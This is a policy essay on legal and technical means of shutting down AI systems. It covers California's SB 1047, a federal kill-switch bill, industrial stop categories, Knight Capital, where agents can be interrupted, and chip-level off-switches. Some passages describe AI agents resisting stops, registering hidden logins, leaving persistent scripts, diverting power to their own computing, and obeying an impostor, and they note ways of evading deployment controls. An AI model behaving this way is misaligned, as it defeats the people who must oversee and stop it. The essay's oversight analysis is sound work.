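He also criticises the triggers, most of which depend on the company's judgement or on a violation that someone has already detected. In the European code of practice, for instance, signatories promise to withdraw a general-purpose model if its risks are unacceptable, but each decides for itself whether they are. The only two risk-based triggers he found that don't depend on the company's view are Korea's test of imminent harm and Vietnam's temporary power over older systems.

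These omissions are serious for agents, but probably less so for simpler systems. A hospital can switch off an ordinary scheduling program and go back to a spreadsheet without a law specifying the order of steps. A statute that specified the steps for every kind of AI would also quickly become outdated. A legislature could instead require each company to write a shutdown and restart plan for its own system and have someone test the plan.

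### SB 1047 and the veto

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and every derivative the developer controlled. A developer that published its model's weights would therefore not have had to shut down other people's copies. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability.

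The bill left it to each developer to set out in advance the conditions for a shutdown. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. According to a digest by the California Legislature, outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the state's Attorney General would have been entitled to see their unredacted reports.

Jackson reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face publicly criticised the bill. Opponents called it a threat to innovation and complained of "technically infeasible requirements". Elon Musk supported the bill.

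Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. Both objections concern the bill's scope and would apply equally to a bill about audits, so they don't show that Newsom thought an off switch was unworkable or undesirable.

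The idea of mandatory shutdown then disappeared from state policy for a while. A 2025 report by experts advising California recommended keeping SB 1047's whistleblower protections, but Jackson notes that it did not mention a kill switch.

### The AI Kill Switch Act in detail

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It went to the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

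Besides the $100 million computing threshold, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives has a $500 million revenue test. A model released in January has no revenue from the year before, so read literally, the bill would place no obligations on its developer for that model until the following January, unless officials treated the model as the same technology as its predecessor. The homeland security secretary could correct this in the yearly update of the definitions.

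A company within the bill's scope would have to maintain four abilities:

- to stop inference;
- to cut off all users;
- to suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the secretary has identified as a risk;
- to shut the system down.

The secretary would have 90 days from enactment to impose these requirements by rule, but 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. Companies might therefore need a way to shut their systems down before the government publishes its standards for doing so. The bill does not require regular drills. The secretary could investigate at any time, but the bill requires an inspection only after a company has confirmed that it carried out an order.

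The secretary must also consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing the system down, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving a customer's work to a backup or an earlier version. Officials would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Congressman Ted Lieu's office, in announcing the bill, listed the ability to throttle a system among the things developers must have, but the bill only requires the secretary to consider throttling.

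The bill requires a company that becomes aware of a covered incident to report it within 15 days, but the company doesn't have to stop the system unless the secretary orders it to. This omission is surprising because the company will usually know about the incident first and can act fastest. The sponsors may have assumed that a company would stop a dangerous system anyway.

### From the order to the appeal

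The secretary acts through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Before giving an order, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determine that a covered incident has occurred. The order may require any of the four actions, as long as the response is proportionate to the incident.

The company must then act as soon as practicable. It must preserve the model weights and the system's telemetry (technical records of its operation), and notify operators and users where it can. After the company confirms that it has carried out the order, the secretary checks this by audit, inspection or another forensic method, and reports the incident and the order to Congress.

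Keeping the weights lets investigators study what went wrong and lets the company restart the system later, but it also leaves a possibly dangerous model that someone could steal. Keeping them seems the better first response, because the company can still delete the weights later but can't easily recover them once they're deleted.

A company that disagrees with the order has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order remains in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not decide within five days, the petition fails. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill does not prevent that court from suspending the order while it hears the case, as US appeals courts normally can.

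The bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting it. If a company repaired the fault after three weeks, the 48-hour deadline for a petition would have passed, and any court review would concern whether the original order was lawful, which it may well have been. The secretary could presumably withdraw the order, but the company would have no formal way to request this, and the secretary would have no deadline to respond.

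Ordinary violations carry a fine of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions, such as ignoring an order, carry a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher fine would soon ruin it. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would lose less by paying $20 million a day than by switching the model off. The fine alone is therefore a weak deterrent for the largest developers. The secretary's power to refer a case to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to enforce the order, is probably a more serious threat.

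One clause could undermine all of these penalties because it excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a missing report, but read literally, it also covers a company that receives a shutdown order, finds that its off switch doesn't work, and takes four weeks to repair it. Congress could easily limit the clause to violations outside an emergency.

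### California tries again

Newsom returned to the subject after the Hugging Face attack, signing Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026. The order gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. It also directed officials to work towards a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation continually checking that the switch worked, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order did not itself require any company to install one.

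The governor named his advisers five days later in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026). They were Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman, who had both worked in the White House, and professors Gillian Hadfield and Rob Reich. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted them and the Office of Emergency Services, and produced the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

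The report combines a shutdown capability with a shutdown order. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the capability as a duty to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting models down. CalMatters reports that developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down in an emergency. This is an advantage over the federal bill, under which a broken switch might go unnoticed until it was needed. The focus on large systems is in tension with Newsom's complaint about SB 1047.

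An auditor that relies on AI companies for work has a reason not to fail them when it watches the demonstration. At a state senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR acknowledged that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. To counter this, the report proposes licences that the state can revoke and suggests that officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

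According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which draws on the Anadolu news agency, state officials could order a shutdown but would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. A developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction against an order, and officials would have to withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

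The rule on rescinding an order covers a point that the federal bill leaves out, but it may be too lenient on the developer. A malfunctioning model stops posing an imminent danger as soon as someone switches it off. If officials must then lift the order, the developer could restart the model with the same fault. It would be better for a statute to require evidence that the developer has corrected the cause before a restart.

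None of this is law. California's legislators could introduce bills when they returned to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, has won a seat in Congress and pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

### A past incident or an imminent threat

The most important difference between the two proposals is when officials may act. The federal bill lets them act only after an incident has occurred. According to UA.News, California's report would let them issue an order on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control.

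Suppose an agent helps run a regional power grid, and engineers discover a fault that will probably make it cut power to several cities at midnight. The agent has not yet disobeyed anyone or hidden anything. If the company refused to act, California's officials could order a halt that afternoon, but the homeland security secretary could not, because no covered incident has occurred.

In other cases the federal power is wider. Concealing even one unimportant action from a monitoring program is a covered incident, and the secretary may order a proportionate response. California's officials could act only if the concealment suggested something much worse. The federal trigger is also easier to apply because investigators can look for an event in the records, while California's trigger depends on a forecast, which is always open to dispute.

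Some of the federal bill's supporters also seem to want the government to have the power to act before harm occurs. In the announcement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which backs the bill, says that it would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The phrase "credible risk" appears in the bill's passage on graduated measures that the secretary must consider, but not in its clause on emergency orders. Congress could add it there without changing much else, and the secretary could then issue an emergency order on the basis of such a risk.

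California's legislators would still have to define their own terms. "Compelling" evidence is a demanding standard for an emergency, and "credible" evidence would be easier to produce quickly. Legislators would also need to define a catastrophe. CalMatters reports that existing state law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage. The death threshold is five times the one in the federal bill's harm clause, and the dollar threshold is ten times. If the legislature reused these thresholds, the state could act earlier than the federal government but against fewer dangers.

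Both powers depend on officials hearing about the problem in time. The federal bill allows 15 days to report an incident, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency power. California's proposal would cut the state's own 15-day limit to 48 hours. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Leaving aside the exclusion for testing, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report this under the federal bill and until 22 July under California's proposal.

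## What counts as shutting a system down

Laws and bills on stopping AI use many verbs, including suspend, withdraw, recall, disable and shut down. People use these words almost interchangeably, but several describe measures that would leave a dangerous system partly running.

In the strict sense, shutting a system down means stopping everything it does, including its scheduled tasks and the tools that act on its behalf, and keeping it off until someone with authority restarts it. The table compares this with seven other measures, again using the example of the hospital's billing agent, which runs on the vendor's servers.

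| Measure | What stops | What continues | How easily people can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Nothing, but the agent works more slowly | All its work, including the harmful part | At once |
| Suspending an account | The hospital's use of the model | Other customers' use; scripts already running at the hospital | At once |
| Disabling one capability | One kind of action, such as resubmitting claims | Everything else the agent can do | Usually quickly |
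| Stopping inference | All new outputs from the vendor's servers | Copies on other servers; scripts that no longer need the model | Often the same day |
| Rolling back | The current version | An earlier version, doing the same job | Easily, if the vendor kept the newer version |
| Withdrawing the product | Customers' access | The vendor's own use; copies that customers hold | In days or weeks |
| Deleting the weights | Any further use of that copy | Copies elsewhere | Only by training the model again |
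| Shutdown | All the agent's activity | Effects it has already had, such as altered claims | By an authorised restart |

Throttling, one of the graduated measures in the federal bill, mainly gives people more time to respond. If the agent is corrupting a thousand records an hour, slowing it to ten might let the staff keep up. Slowing it would do little good if the danger is a single action, such as deleting the whole database.

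The official name of a measure can be misleading. In December 2023 the US road safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. The recall was a software update that added restrictions and driver alerts, and Perez points out that every car stayed on the road.

A narrow order can also force a company to withdraw a system from everyone if it cannot block only the users the order covers. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not finish restoring access until 1 July.

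Deletion is the most final of these measures, but outsiders can hardly check it, because anyone with access to a model can quickly copy its weights. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, the company behind a photo app, to delete models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The commission had to rely on a sworn statement from the company that it had complied.

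Technical cut-offs account for few of the recorded stops. Perez studied 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and found that the system was interrupted in only 241 of them. Companies withdrew or suspended the system themselves in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, and courts did so in 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34, and a technical cut-off inside the system worked in 32.

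Two language models did the initial sorting and agreed in about 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, so the exact figures are uncertain. The database also over-represents failures, because a cut-off that prevents harm within a second rarely makes the news, so technical stops are probably more common than this count suggests.

### The safe state

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure leaked away, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the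 town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

A stopped system is in a safe state if neither it nor whatever depended on it causes further harm. The train had stopped, but it was not in a safe state, because switching off the locomotive had removed the power that was keeping the train still.

A well-drafted shutdown order can let operations already under way come to a safe stop. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, the order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing".

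An AI agent can leave unfinished work behind. Suppose the billing agent cancels two hundred claims to correct them, and someone cuts it off after it has resubmitted half. The other hundred no longer exist in the insurers' systems, and the hospital will not get paid for them unless a clerk finds out which ones they were. A safe stop would have let the agent finish the batch or kept a list of the remaining claims for a clerk to work from.

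People may also depend on the system. Perez imagines an agent that allocates a country's electricity and diverts so much of it to its own computing that the desalination plants fail. Halting the agent ends the diversion, but the plants need days to recover, and the country has no other source for most of its drinking water. The safe state for such a system has to include a reserve supply of water, which software engineers can't provide.

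### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

Engineers who build industrial machines have a vocabulary for different ways of stopping. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* sets out three categories, which differ in what happens to the power supply of the actuators, the parts that move the machine:

- Category 0 removes the power immediately. Engineers call this an uncontrolled stop.
- Category 1 uses the power to bring the machine to a controlled stop and then removes it.
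- Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop but leaves the power available.

Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains the practical difference for a robot arm. In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may swing away from its planned path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path until it stands still.

The stop categories describe how a machine stops, while an emergency stop is a function that a person sets off with a single action, according to Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*. On the ABB robot described in ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, the emergency stop can trigger a category 0 or category 1 stop. The manual warns that the emergency stop must not replace other safeguards. The same caution should apply to AI, since a button is useful only after somebody has noticed a problem.

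For a self-driving car at motorway speed, a category 0 stop would be dangerous. Without power to its motor, steering and brakes, the car would coast through traffic with nothing steering it. If its brakes locked on automatically when the power was cut, it would stop abruptly in a moving lane. In a category 1 stop, the car would pull over to the hard shoulder, stop and switch off. A category 2 stop would leave it able to move again, which might help if it had stopped somewhere unsafe.

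Cutting the power to a chemical reactor may make it more dangerous, because the reaction can go on producing heat after the cooling pumps stop. A category 1 stop would shut off the supply of chemicals, cool the vessel and release the pressure before cutting the power. A category 2 stop would keep the pumps ready in case the temperature rose again. But engineers can make a loss of power much safer, for instance by using valves that spring into a safe position when the current fails. Perez describes such fail-safe designs as common in process plants.

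Suppose an AI balances supply and demand on a power grid. Its access to the power stations and substations is its nearest equivalent to actuators. A category 0 stop would revoke that access at once. The power stations would keep following their last instructions, which would soon be wrong as demand changed. Unless other controls took over, the imbalance could black out whole cities. In a category 1 stop, the AI would keep balancing the grid until human operators or a simpler program had taken over, then lose its access. A category 2 stop would leave the AI idle but still connected.

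The grid case shows a weakness in applying these categories to AI. A category 1 stop relies on a working controller, but people may no longer trust the controller. Robot makers don't rely on a faulty controller to manage its own stop, and Universal Robots uses category 0 when the fault is in the safety-related parts of the control system. For the grid, the choice would be between a possible blackout and several more minutes under a misbehaving AI.

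The solution is to assign the shutdown procedure to something other than the AI, such as a simple backup program that is always ready to run the grid. Operators could then revoke the AI's access at once and the grid would still reach a safe state. A law that requires a shutdown capability for critical infrastructure should therefore also require a tested fallback. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not mention a fallback, but it arguably already requires one for high-risk systems because it requires a halt "in a safe state".

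### Four kinds of stop

Even a well-designed stop needs someone to use it, and what that person must know varies widely. Perez distinguishes four paradigms of interruption, typified by escalators, process plants, railways and agentic AI.

People may fail to stop an escalator even when the danger is visible, anyone present may press the button, and stopping is generally safe. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. A stop button with the legally required markings was beside him.

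According to Hoodline's *Davis Square Horror MBTA Boss Grapples With Escalator Death Video* (2026), more than a dozen people walked past McCluskey. It took about 18 minutes for anyone to call 911, and more than 22 for a transit employee to press the button. He died ten days later. Perez reports that two people pulled at him briefly and moved on, so at least some passersby saw that he was in trouble but did not press the button.

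Making the button more conspicuous has a drawback, because a sudden stop can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator buttons for fear of pranks, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. Boston's transit authority, which runs Davis station, began a campaign after McCluskey's death to remind riders that they could press the button. In July the same escalator trapped someone else, and the person just ahead hit the button, as WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports. The victim had only a hand injury. In June, passers-by had stopped an escalator in another entrapment, and rescuers freed the person unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). Two rescues are too few to show that the campaign worked, but they do show that a prompt stop can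 limit injuries.

At a process plant, such as a refinery, the person who stops the system needs training because the steps have to happen in the right order. The worker who sees a danger may not be qualified to stop the system. California's refinery rules, adopted after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, deal with this by letting any employee recommend a shutdown and letting the qualified operator in charge order one. But trained operators can still misread an alarm. In 2014, operators at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, heard high-pressure alarms and blamed a familiar problem with condensed water. The pressure actually came from methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, inside the equipment. A release of the same chemical killed four workers.

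Stopping a train also takes coordination. A train that stops between stations may be in the path of the one behind it, so on modern trains in Britain a passenger alarm pulled between stations sends a message to the driver, who decides where to stop. Passengers may not know this. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but nobody told them so, and when they saw no response, about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

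A person trying to stop an agentic AI system may need all of this at once, as well as the cooperation of several companies, because the developer, the customer and the owner of the servers can each stop only part of the system. The person also needs a way to prove their authority, since an off switch that anyone could use would invite sabotage. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

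Perez adds that an agent, unlike an escalator or a train, may resist being stopped. He doesn't strictly rank the four paradigms by difficulty, and real systems can combine them. Stopping many AI systems, such as an ordinary scheduling program, is still much like stopping an escalator.

### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

Financial firms have faced runaway software for longer than AI companies have. On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, which accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, made billions of dollars' worth of unintended stock trades. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the morning's events.

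The program was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. It still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders carrying the marker started the old function on the eighth server. Power Peg was meant to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the counter that triggered the stop.

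Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Over the next 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Senior staff saw a large position building up from the opening. Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This in effect returned those servers to the dangerous earlier version and activated Power Peg on them too.

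By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million for each minute the router had run. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Stopping the router ended the trading, but Knight still had to get rid of the shares it had bought.

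Nothing in this case suggests that the router resisted shutdown or was technically difficult to disconnect. Knight had no procedure for halting it when it malfunctioned and no guidance for staff on when to disconnect a faulty system. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Another part of the firm had an automatic shutdown for some of its trading strategies, but stopping the router depended on people who were still trying to understand the fault. They would have done better to disconnect it first and investigate afterwards.

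### The kill functions that trading firms must have

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and its main requirements had applied since July 2011. The rule requires brokers with direct access to the market to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. These controls act as an automatic stop that doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. The chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply.

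Knight's compliance staff concluded that the firm's controls satisfied the rule, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked. They had not considered what would happen if the router itself went wrong. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, which was not what the rule required him to certify. The resulting case was the first the SEC brought under the rule, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, and Knight paid $12 million to settle it.

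Article 12 of the EU's technical standard RTS 6 requires an investment firm to be able to cancel immediately "any or all" of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Knowing the source of each order makes a partial stop possible. AI companies would need similar records to halt one customer's agents without halting everyone's.

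*Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's securities regulator ESMA, allows a trading firm to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button wired to all its systems, as long as one decision by the firm can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. ESMA also recommends gradual procedures where a sudden withdrawal might disrupt the market. This is a sound model for an AI law because it specifies the result and leaves the design to people who know the system.

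Article 18 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), in the FCA's handbook, requires trading venues to have their own kill function. A venue must be able to cancel a firm's orders if the firm asks because it is technically unable to cancel them itself, if there are erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a regulator has suspended trading. The venue can therefore still cancel the orders if the firm's own kill switch fails.

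Article 12 has limits that matter for AI as well. It applies only to orders that nobody has yet accepted, so it cannot undo completed trades. Cancelling old orders also does not stop a program from sending new ones. Knight's router sent orders continuously and millions went through, so the firm would have needed to block new orders, as the American rule already required.

It is hard to judge how well these rules work. Knight broke the American rule for a year while believing that it complied, but one failure reveals little about how many others the rule has prevented. A firm that halts a faulty program within two seconds has no reason to publicize the fault. Regulators could learn more by requiring firms to report each emergency use of a kill function and how long it took. An AI law could include the same requirement from the start.

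## Whether a frontier AI system can be switched off

A frontier model runs on computers that somebody owns, and the owner can turn them off. Perez adds that a model only produces output, and that a separate program has to act on it. If a model outputs a request to send an email, a program with access to the mail account has to send it. That program is conventional software, so engineers can stop it by, for example, revoking a password or closing a connection, whatever the model produces.

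People who disagree about whether a kill switch is practical are mostly talking about different systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites one group of researchers who call it "highly feasible" for a cloud provider to cut off a customer, and another who call remote control through the chips "highly speculative". Both groups are probably right. Whether anyone can switch off a particular system depends on how many copies of the model exist, who runs them, and what the agent has already started elsewhere.

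### Where someone can interrupt an agent

Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. The table rearranges his list and adds the user account, the stored weights, and the network. Developers publish almost nothing about their stop features, so the speeds in the table are rough estimates based on how each mechanism works.

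| Point | Who controls it | How fast a stop acts | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account | The company serving the model | Seconds to minutes | Other customers' use; the customer's own agent program |
| Credentials and tools | The customer, or the owner of the service that the agent logs in to | At the next login check | The model and the agent program |
| Inference service | The company serving the model | Minutes, or longer across many servers | Copies that others serve; actions already under way |
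| Cloud region | The cloud operator | Minutes | Programs and models in other regions |
| Stored weights | Whoever holds that copy | When the servers next restart | Servers that have already loaded the weights; other copies |
| Chips and their power | The owner or the data centre | At once | Work on other chips; effects elsewhere |
| Network | The site's operator or its internet provider | At once | Everything inside the site |

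Closing an account is quick but easy to get around, because a customer can open another account or spread requests over many accounts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists this among the threats to controls on models in use. Checking customers' identities is also harder when a model is in use than during training, where a cloud provider deals with a few large customers who book long jobs. A company that serves a model receives a huge number of small requests, many of them from other programs.

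Revoking credentials is often the most precise way to stop an agent, because it ends access to one bank account or database without affecting anything else. But it may not take effect immediately, because some services check credentials only when they issue a temporary pass, then accept the pass until it expires, perhaps an hour later. Perez also warns that an agent program that loses one tool may retry, use another tool or send the task by a different route.

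Precautions against breakdowns can interfere with a shutdown. Many companies set their programs to restart automatically in a second cloud region if the first one fails, and an emergency stop can trigger that restart because it looks like a failure. Deleting the stored weights doesn't immediately stop a server that has already loaded them into memory, which can keep answering until someone restarts it. Cutting the power stops everything on the premises, but it may corrupt the logs that investigators need.

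The Hugging Face incident revealed a point of interruption that Perez had not listed. OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Closing that store would have stopped the agents from communicating with one another, though each could have carried on alone.

A law could at least require companies to measure how long it takes to stop their AI systems. Microsoft's 2022 internal standard for responsible AI has developers describe how they would return to an earlier version or turn off a feature, and how long each step takes to reach every place where the system runs. According to Perez, the standard doesn't require them to build the ability to do either.

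### A fleet of a thousand sessions

Suppose a hospital chain runs 1,000 sessions of its billing agent at once. A session is one running copy of the agent program, working through its own list of claims. The chain has spread its sessions over three sites:

- 600 run in a cloud region in Virginia and use the model on the developer's own servers.
- 250 run in a cloud region in Oregon and use a copy of the same model that a cloud partner serves.
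- 150 run in the chain's own machine room and use an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download.

The insurers have issued 40 logins for their claims systems, and 25 sessions share each login. The agents have also left 30 scripts that resubmit claims every night, without using a model, on computers in the machine room. Twenty-five of the scripts use the insurers' logins, and the other five use an extra login that an agent registered for itself and that nobody at the chain knows about.

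| Stop | Sessions with a working model | Sessions able to change claims | Scripts able to change claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 |
| Developer closes the chain's account | 400 | 400 | 30 |
| Developer stops inference for all its customers | 400 | 400 | 30 |
| Developer and cloud partner both stop serving the model | 150 | 150 | 30 |
| Developer deletes its stored weights | 1,000, falling to 400 when its servers restart | The same | 30 |
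| Cloud operator shuts down the Virginia region | 400, rising to 1,000 if the programs restart elsewhere | The same | 30 |
| Insurers revoke the 40 logins | 1,000 | None | 5 |
| Chain disconnects its machine room from the internet | 1,000 | 850 | None until it reconnects |

Closing one account stops this fleet as effectively as stopping inference for everyone, without cutting off the developer's other customers. Stopping inference for everyone makes sense only if the danger lies in the model itself and could appear wherever people use it.

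Revoking the logins is the most effective single step, and it doesn't require the developer. It protects the claims immediately, but all 1,000 sessions still have a working model. That would matter a great deal if the agents had started breaking into other companies' computers, because they wouldn't need the insurers' logins to continue.

Stopping everything would require the insurers to revoke the logins, the developer and the cloud partner to stop serving the model, and the chain to shut down its own machines and find the five remaining scripts. A law that binds only the developer would leave 400 sessions and all 30 scripts running.

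Perez recommends that before a system goes into use, everyone who would have to cooperate to stop it should be bound by a plan. In this example, the plan could list every login and script, and have the insurers revoke the logins first, since that is fast and easy to reverse. But the plan would have missed the unknown login unless someone had regularly compared the list with the insurers' records.

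Stopping the agents does not withdraw the claims they have already filed, so Perez suggests delaying the final effect of certain actions, for instance by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. The insurers could hold every change an agent makes for a day before acting on it. That would slow honest claims too, so it is worth doing only where a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo.

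### Hosted, shared and published models

A shutdown mandate on the developer works best when the developer hosts every copy of the model, because it can then stop all inference without asking anyone, and an inspector can watch. The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is good public evidence that a developer can cut off its customers at short notice. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

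The mandate fully covers such a model but not customers' agent programs or the scripts those programs have left behind. It also depends on the developer keeping the weights secure, since it can't stop a stolen copy.

When cloud partners also serve the model, or customers run it on their own machines, the developer depends on them to shut it down. It can write a shutdown clause into its contracts and stop supplying updates, but it can't switch the model off in someone else's data centre. A partner may also be in a country whose government does not recognise the shutdown order. The EU AI Act requires a company that supplies a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its own suppliers on technical access and help, but Perez points out that the Act does not require the agreement to cover their obligations to each other in a shutdown.

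The developer may also struggle to confirm that a partner has complied. Among the threats in Ansari's survey of controls on models in use is a company that lies about which model it is running. The survey covers twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict such models, and for fifteen of them the basic technology is already in commercial use. But that readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill and resources. None of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. (The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.)

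Voluntary cooperation among antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names helped contain the Conficker worm, a malicious program that began spreading between computers in November 2008. One participant later said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything" because members would have quit. An AI shutdown that relied on voluntary cooperation would have the same weakness, and it might have only hours to work.

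A developer that publishes its weights gives up nearly all its power to stop the model. It can still shut down its own hosted version and take down the download page, but neither step affects copies that people already have. A website that distributes models can likewise only prevent new downloads, and in his survey Perez found no law that applies to such sites. Built-in safeguards don't solve the problem either because, as Ansari notes, anyone with the weights can remove them by training the model further.

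The authorities would also have difficulty finding the copies. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that infrared sensors can detect. However, according to Ansari's hardware survey, power use alone doesn't distinguish AI from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. Nobody has published an estimate of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. People can also compress some capable models enough to run them on consumer hardware, whose power use and heat wouldn't stand out.

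A mandate on the developer therefore accomplishes very little once the weights are public. The AI Kill Switch Act could make a company stop hosting a model, but not recall copies it had already published. To be able to stop a model everywhere, legislators have to act before its developer publishes the weights. But then a hospital could no longer protect itself from a supplier's bankruptcy or a foreign government's order by keeping its own copy.

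### Off-switches inside the chips

Every copy of a large model needs chips to run on, including copies nobody knows about. Some researchers therefore want to put the off-switch in the chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each AI chip. Each block would control a simple but essential operation, such as addition or passing data between parts of the chip.

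A security block works as a dead man's switch, which stops a machine unless somebody keeps it going. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. The block needs regular permission to continue:

1. The block generates a random number that it will use only once. The chip's owner passes this number to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
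2. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number with a secret key and returns the result, which is the licence.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. A public key can confirm a signature but can't create one, so the chip holds no secret worth stealing.
4. A valid licence adds to a usage allowance in the block, and each operation reduces the allowance by one.
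5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip's work, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

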